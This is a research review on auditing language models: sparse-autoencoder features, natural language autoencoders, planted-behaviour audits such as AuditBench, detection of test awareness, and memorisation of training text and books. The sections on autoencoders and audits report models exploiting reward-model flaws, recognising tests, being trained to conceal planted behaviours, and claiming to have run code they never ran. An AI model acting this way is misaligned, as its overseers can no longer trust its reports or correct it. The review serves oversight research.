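A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and a feature that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. In random models, the features mostly kept responding to one or a few words. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also has an entropy of about 2.1.

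### Do two training runs give the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If the method uncovered the model's own features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. The features come out in a different order each time, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match them one to one across the two autoencoders, maximizing their overall similarity. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

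The two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per run, and 42 per cent for the smaller Pythia 160M. Some of the unshared features were meaningful, so each run misses some meaningful features that another run would have found. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. The most similar feature in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words.

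The amount of overlap depends heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in older designs that use the sparsity penalty than in TopK. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder three times on a very small Pythia model. With 64 active features, 64 per cent of the features in one run recurred in both of the others, but with 256, only 3.4 per cent did. They used a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 30 per cent.

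A sparse autoencoder can score well on ordinary measures such as reconstruction even when few of its features match those found with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference version trained on 500 million words and word fragments. After 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched. After 50 million, 29 per cent did.

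### The case for the features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account of the differences between runs. They trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a close match. About 52 per cent of the features were stable (recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs) and about 10 per cent were unstable (recurring in at most 5 per cent). This matching rule was also looser than Paulo and Belrose's.

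Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Deleting stable features did far more damage than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features are active less often. According to their descriptions, stable features tended to stand for phrases and ideas, such as "no longer" and similar negations, while unstable ones tended to stand for fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word.

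The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, called a subspace, so they were not simply noise. Different sets of directions can span the same subspace. To show that this could happen in a sparse autoencoder, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but recovered the ones in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

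Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones better than interpretability does. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the feature descriptions could still score highly, but the stable features largely disappeared. An auditor may not need dozens of runs to identify stable features, because Lim and colleagues predicted which features would recur from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87.

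This is a good answer to the objection that the features are arbitrary, but it helps less with rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by the average effect on ordinary text. A feature that matters once in 100,000 applications will barely affect that average, though it may be the only one that matters to an auditor.

### What an auditor can use the features for

The safest use of these features is to generate hypotheses. Suppose the auditor of model A finds a feature that activates strongly for many rejected applicants, and the passages that activate it most are all addresses in one district. She can change the district on some applications and see whether the hiring score moves. If it does, the experiment is evidence that the district affects the score, whether or not another training run would have produced the same feature.

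Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used the features in a similar way to predict the results of clinical trials. A language model named 11,082 features of Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,772 of the names passed when a second model tested them on new passages. Shen measured how often past trials containing each concept had finished or ended early, and gave the relevant findings to another language model that was judging a new trial. Its accuracy at predicting completion, averaged over the two outcomes, rose from 61 to 71 per cent. When Shen reversed the findings, accuracy fell below 61 per cent, so the content of the findings mattered. When Shen used random directions instead of trained features, about half as large a share could be named, which is some evidence that training finds better features. The paper audits trial plans. Its features show how Llama represents a plan, but not what happens inside the model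 that makes the final prediction.

An auditor can also check whether the features as a whole preserve what the model needs for its predictions. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and derive an upper limit on the original model's average prediction error. The limit is the sum of the error with the reconstructions in place, the change in error they cause, an allowance for new inputs that need features not seen before, and a margin for sampling. For three models, including Llama 3 8B, the limit was lower than the error of a program that gives every word the same probability. This is a weak test, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the limit does not cover the meaning of individual features.

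If the auditor wants to cite a score as evidence that the features are meaningful, she should follow the procedure Korznikov and colleagues recommend. This means training the three handicapped versions on the same data, repeating the training with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each score separately.

She cannot certify that a concept is absent. If she searches model A's features for ethnicity and finds nothing, that is weak evidence, because the best design missed 57 per cent of the features present in the artificial data with rare and common features. More runs help only slowly. Even with nine, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run. Ethnicity might also be spread over separate features for surnames, schools and districts, none of which looks like ethnicity by itself. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case from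 earlier work, in which a feature for words starting with L could stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" had a feature of its own.

When a researcher already knows the concept and has labels for it, an ordinary probe usually works better than a sparse autoencoder. Chanin cites several comparisons in which simple methods that use labels beat sparse autoencoders, including one by Google DeepMind on a safety-related probing task.

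## Can a model's internal states be translated into text that an auditor can trust?

A sparse autoencoder leaves the auditor with tens of thousands of features that someone still has to interpret. A plain English description of each activation would be easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for producing such descriptions, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic, whose researchers published the method, already uses NLAs to examine its new Claude language models before release, so it matters whether the descriptions are true.

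### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study (the target). The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one word, and writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, computes an activation from those passages without seeing the original.

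Training reduces the average reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstructed activation *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they earn a high reward, and the reward is higher when the reconstruction error is smaller.

Training two plain copies this way proved unstable, because language models had never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the snippet's final activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Explained variance, which is also used to score sparse autoencoders, was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6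 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

The summaries also shaped the descriptions. Claude was prompted to say what a language model reading the snippet must be thinking about, so the verbaliser first learned to describe thoughts by imitating Claude's guesses about another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Why a false description can give a good reconstruction

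In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still be wrong about what the activation does.

Suppose a verbaliser for the hiring model A outputs "the model distrusts this applicant" for every application from one district and "the model trusts this applicant" for all the others. The reconstructor can learn to associate the first sentence with activations from that district and reconstruct them well. The explained variance would then be high even if model A represented only a postcode and nothing like distrust.

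When Anthropic left out the summary stage in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their explained variance went up, so a high score doesn't guarantee readable text. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the style it learned from the summaries. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend more on the text's meaning than on its exact wording. But these tests can't rule out the problem in the hiring example, because "distrusts this applicant" would still identify the district after being paraphrased or translated.

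A description can also mix true and false claims, which is a reason to judge each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do this with the reconstructor by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to provide more than a weak check.

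### Invented details

The false claims are often specific. Given activations from a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found a substantial rate of confabulation, which stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The researchers therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and not relying on any single claim.

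These findings cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the input. If a description states that the model is trying to avoid detection, the auditor has no text to compare it with, and the error rate for such claims is unknown.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the checkable errors in descriptions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. For the last 50 steps of training, they had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The extra reward covers only claims that the judging model can verify, so claims about the target's reasoning may be no more accurate than before. An auditor might trust those claims too readily because the rest of the description has fewer obvious mistakes.

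### Checking a description against other evidence

The most convincing NLA result was later confirmed without using the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on five such conversations, each with a different language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

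The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's real language was Russian. One possible cause was fine-tuning examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers followed this lead and found evidence for it in the training data, which contained examples of exactly this kind.

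Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. Finally, they pushed the model's own activation in that direction:

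*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edit in this experiment put the word "mouse" into the description, so the push may simply have made "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushing the activation accordingly produced more odd numbers than a push in a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues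 take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the push might act like an extra instruction in the prompt, in which case the model would respond the same way whether the activation held a belief or just a record of the task. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

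### Signs that a model has recognised a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. A model's responses sometimes mention that it may be being tested, but its activations might contain that information even when its responses don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for this in Opus 4.6. For each conversation, they took 50 random words or word fragments from the model's responses and generated a description of the activations at each. They counted the conversation as test-aware if another model judged that at least one description mentioned being tested.

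Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16 per cent of conversations in a test of destructive coding counted as test-aware, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

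The researchers then tried to change the score. Pushing the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised it, pushing them away lowered it, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it. This is reasonable evidence that the score tracks something related to tests. Šekrst and Geld point out that it might track artificial phrasing or the format of benchmark questions. A score that tracked either of these would respond to the same changes.

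The percentages depend on the counting rule. If each description had a 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 22 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would be counted wrongly. The low score on ordinary conversations shows that mistakes are much rarer there, but they may be more common in text that resembles an exam. The rule can also miss real cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion of being tested appeared openly in the model's own text more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 sampled positions usually missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the score only to compare tests or conditions.

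Sampling more positions would help, but it takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation, which makes it impractical to read every position in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips.

### Whose knowledge does the text contain?

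A verbaliser is a language model with associations learned in its own training. If an activation preserves an applicant's surname, the verbaliser might infer the applicant's likely ethnicity and add it to the description, even if model A, the hiring model, never inferred it. The auditor would then attribute the verbaliser's inference to model A.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two older methods get information from a model's activations that isn't already in its input text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training, while LIT trains the language model, or verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. Li and colleagues compared both methods with a language model given only the original text. On factual questions, such as which currency a country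 uses, LIT was right 64 per cent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the model with only the text. Patchscopes was right 38 per cent of the time. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then trained the target on biographies of invented people that the verbaliser had not seen, and confirmed that the target had learned each person's home country, food and sport. Both methods scored zero on questions about these people when given the target's activations. When only the verbaliser had learned the biographies, its answers were right 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the question and method. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since the verbaliser's training data had ten or fewer possible answers to each question. But LIT got 45 per cent of the favourite foods right,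 which is hard to explain by luck. The information must have come from the verbaliser, because the target had never learned it.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, which are partly protected against this problem. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so the two encode much the same information, and its training rewards it for describing the activation. But when both models encode a fact that appears in the description, the auditor cannot easily tell which model it came from.

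Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can at least contain more than the target would report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. With almost all of their 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The NLA's verbaliser may have made some of these inferences itself, since Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, made them much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone.

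Other experiments applied a verbaliser to a fine-tuned copy of the model it was made for, as an auditor might do to avoid training a new one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. Verbalisers made for the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and had the verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of their models. The result is useful for auditing derived models, though a verbaliser might also infer a word such as "moon" from the hints in the text.

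NLAs have been less helpful in determining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether the answer changed, to establish whether the square had misled it. They then had another model try to infer this from the NLA's description. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved it much further. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

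### Scoring a tool by what its user finds

Nobody can look up the true meaning of an activation, so researchers have begun to score these tools by whether they help an investigator find a behaviour planted in a model, where the right answer is known.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The Haiku model had learned about the flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave those recipes higher scores. A second Claude model acted as the auditor, and succeeded if it discovered that the trained model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with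 an NLA, according to Anthropic's summary, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

The NLA's training text did not include the invented study, but its two models had started as copies of the target, which had already learned about it. The descriptions could therefore have drawn on what the verbaliser had already learned about the study as well as on the activations. That would not prevent an auditor from finding the cause of the behaviour, but it would weaken any claim about what the target was representing at a particular moment. The results also depended on the layer, which an auditor would not normally know how to choose in advance. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not the reward-model flaws behind them.

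In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools, though not NLAs, on a much larger set of targets. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, choosing its own questions and which tools to use over many steps. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

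| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus continuing a piece of raw text | 34.5–35.0 |
| The same, with a second model writing many openings | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools were black-box tools in which a second model generated many varied prompts. One had the target continue raw text, another had it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third supplied the first words of the target's answer. These tools succeeded in 52 to 58 per cent of runs. On the models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger protection, the white-box tools lowered the average by three or four percentage points.

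Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool, as it did in two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue raw text. In other cases it drew the wrong conclusion, or none. For example, one target had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing the activations towards honesty was harmful because targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

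The gap is a good reason to use audit success as a metric. The success rate covers every step from the first measurement to the auditor's conclusion, so it reflects all of these failures, which a score for the tool's output alone would have missed. Using an agent as the auditor also makes the test repeatable, since a human investigator cannot repeat an audit after learning the answer.

### What planted behaviours leave untested

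A high success rate on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from training as a whole. Depending on how they planted the behaviour, the agent's success rate, averaged across tools, ranged from 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Nobody knows which type is more like a commercial model with a problem its developer has not noticed.

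The scoring rule ignores false accusations. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit, but an auditor who made ten allegations in a legal filing and could support only one would be in serious trouble. The success rate also doesn't show what the agent would report about a model with nothing planted in it. A fuller test would include such models and count the problems the agent reports in them.

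Behaviours that nobody planted are a harder test, but somebody must first establish that they exist. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied one that other researchers had found through a large search for revealing prompts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of this, but allowed only 5 per cent of the trainable weights to change. The model reached 64 per cent of the score it got when all of them could change. It reached 0 per cent on two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The model seems to learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a tendency towards it. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before using this method, and Kane and colleagues did not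 compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-held aim of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into components and explaining how these work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is focusing on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

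One reason Lindsey gives is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, black-box tools may lose the advantage they had in AuditBench. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations.

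## How much of its training text has a model memorised?

An auditor can use probes, features and written descriptions of activations to look for concepts and behaviours in a model. She may also need to know whether the model has memorised particular documents. Model B, for example, may owe some of its 85 per cent accuracy to a leaked copy of the firm's old applications in its training data. If it memorised them, it could also repeat applicants' personal details to other users.

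A model has memorised a text if its weights hold information specific to that text, beyond the general patterns that help with any text of the same kind. Memorisation and general patterns are hard to tell apart from a model's output. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that produces all 31 digits may have stored them, or it may have learned to multiply. Predictable texts cause the same problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that its model's continuations of computer code looked memorised, and attributes this to the repetitive structure of code. A model may well have memorised a famous quotation, but from any of the many web pages that contain it.

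### Completing passages word for word

The most common way to measure memorisation is to give the model the first part of a passage from its training data, let it continue with the most likely word at each step, and check whether the result exactly matches the rest of the passage. The memorisation rate is the share of tested passages that match.

The rate means little without a comparison. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended, which it could not have memorised. The lengths are in tokens.

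| Length of the continuation | Training passages completed, % | Rate expected for unseen passages, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54 | 1.84 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74 | 0.04 |

With 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation (1.84/7.54) would also occur on text the model had never seen. With 50 tokens, only one "unseen" passage matched, and its text was in fact in the training data.

Morris and colleagues are more sceptical of this kind of evidence. They trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so all the successful completions came from general patterns. Cooper and colleagues reply that a completion is good evidence of memorisation if its probability is well above that of comparable unseen text. Both can be right, since a model may memorise almost nothing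 from text that appears once and a great deal from text that appears hundreds of times.

### The probability of a whole passage

Exact completion gives only a yes or a no. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50, the test records a failure, although in ordinary use, where software picks words at random according to their probabilities, the model would often produce the correct word. A finer measure is the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

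*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a leaked application contains the words "I ran the night shift at Harwich cold store", and the auditor gives model B everything up to and including "at". If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Harwich", then 0.5 to "cold" and 0.9 to "store", the phrase has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The model would complete the sentence this way in about 27 of every 100 attempts. The probability falls quickly as passages get longer, so fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

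If the developer shares the token probabilities, the auditor can calculate *p* in a single pass, without generating text. With only the model's outputs, she might need thousands of attempts to notice a passage with a probability of 0.001.

To decide how high a probability must be, Cooper and colleagues compare the passage with *N* similar passages that the model cannot have seen:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

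If the auditor scores a suspect application against 999 written after model B's release, and 4 of those score at least as high, the *p*-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The new applications must resemble the old ones in everything that affects the score. If the firm has since redesigned its form, the comparison is unsound. Testing many documents also produces false alarms. If she tested 1,000 applications at a cut-off of 0.005 and none had leaked, she would still wrongly flag about five.

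Testing on unseen text also reveals methods that would make a model produce almost any sentence, whether or not the model had memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for a prompt to elicit a chosen quotation. It worked on a famous line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model was trained.

### Membership inference

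Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's average penalty per token, −ln *p*, which tends to be lower for text the model has trained on. The analyst picks a cut-off and classifies everything below it as training text.

Membership inference can detect traces of training text that the completion test misses. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, although the model could not complete any training passage. The traces become harder to detect as the training data grow. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (essentially its weights), the score fell from 0.96 with 19 million training passages to 0.55 with 171 million.

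Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to such results. It predicts a score of 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they take to include all current language models. One model they cite has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The prediction applies to this simple method and to the average text, so the test may still detect a text that was repeated many times. For an ordinary document that appeared once, such as a single job application, the auditor should expect the test not to show whether the model trained on it. She also could not use a high penalty to rule out that model B trained on the document, because models do not memorise everything they train on.

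### Capacity in bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorise in total. They measure memorisation as compression. A text to which a model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, the same rule that Voita and Titov used to score probes. The analyst encodes the text once with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language, and once with whichever of the reference model and the model under test gives it the higher probability. The saving is what they call unintended memorisation:

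memorisation = max(0, log₂ *p*(tested model) − log₂ *p*(reference model))

If a sentence takes 60 bits to encode with the reference model and 45 with the tested one, the tested model has memorised 15 bits of it. This estimate depends on the reference model, because a weak one would make general knowledge look like memorisation.

To avoid this problem when measuring capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. As they increased the number of sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the bits used to store each parameter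 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with its own family of models and got about 0.78 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies the small sets of extra weights that developers often use in fine-tuning. It reports 2.00 bits with one base model and treats its estimates as lower bounds. The figure of 3.6 is therefore a result for one design and training method.

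The capacity estimate is still useful for rough arithmetic. If it holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, far larger than those in the random-sequence experiments, the model can memorise at most 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text took up about 7 terabytes, so it could have stored only about 0.05 per cent of that in full. But 3.6 gigabytes could hold 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, even without compression. A capacity estimate can therefore refute the claim that a model contains all of its training data, but it cannot show whether the model contains a particular novel.

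### Books in open-weight models

Copyright claims concern particular works, and a rate averaged over a whole dataset can hide how much of any one work a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured memorisation one book at a time. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the maker of the Llama models.

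For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would produce 50 tokens given the 50 before them. A book's coverage is the share of its text, measured in characters, that falls within at least one passage whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

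| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1%, % | At *p* ≥ 10%, % | At *p* ≥ 50%, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

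At the main threshold of 0.1 per cent, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter*, 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* and 12.5 per cent of *Beloved*. Two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered 3.9 and 5.8 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Llama 3.1 70B could also reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words. Yet its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2 per cent, and its average rate over random passages from Books3 was about 0.6 per cent, so anyone who saw only that average would conclude that the model memorises very little.

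Two checks support these figures. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, gave high probabilities only to widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. When the researchers tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

### Why a low rate is only a lower bound

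A threshold of 0.1 per cent also seemed far too strict, because the probabilities for the unseen books' own prose never came near it. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four books from Books3. Each threshold was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in a newer book by the same author, after quotations from older works were removed. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

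One newer book is weak evidence for setting a threshold, though the result does not depend on the exact value. When Cooper and colleagues made the threshold 100,000 times higher, *The Da Vinci Code* still came out at 55.6 per cent. A bigger problem for a copyright claim is that they removed quotations only from the newer books, so lines that an older book quotes from elsewhere still count towards its total.

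Most of this text would never appear in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. A test based on generated text would therefore miss most of what the model had stored.

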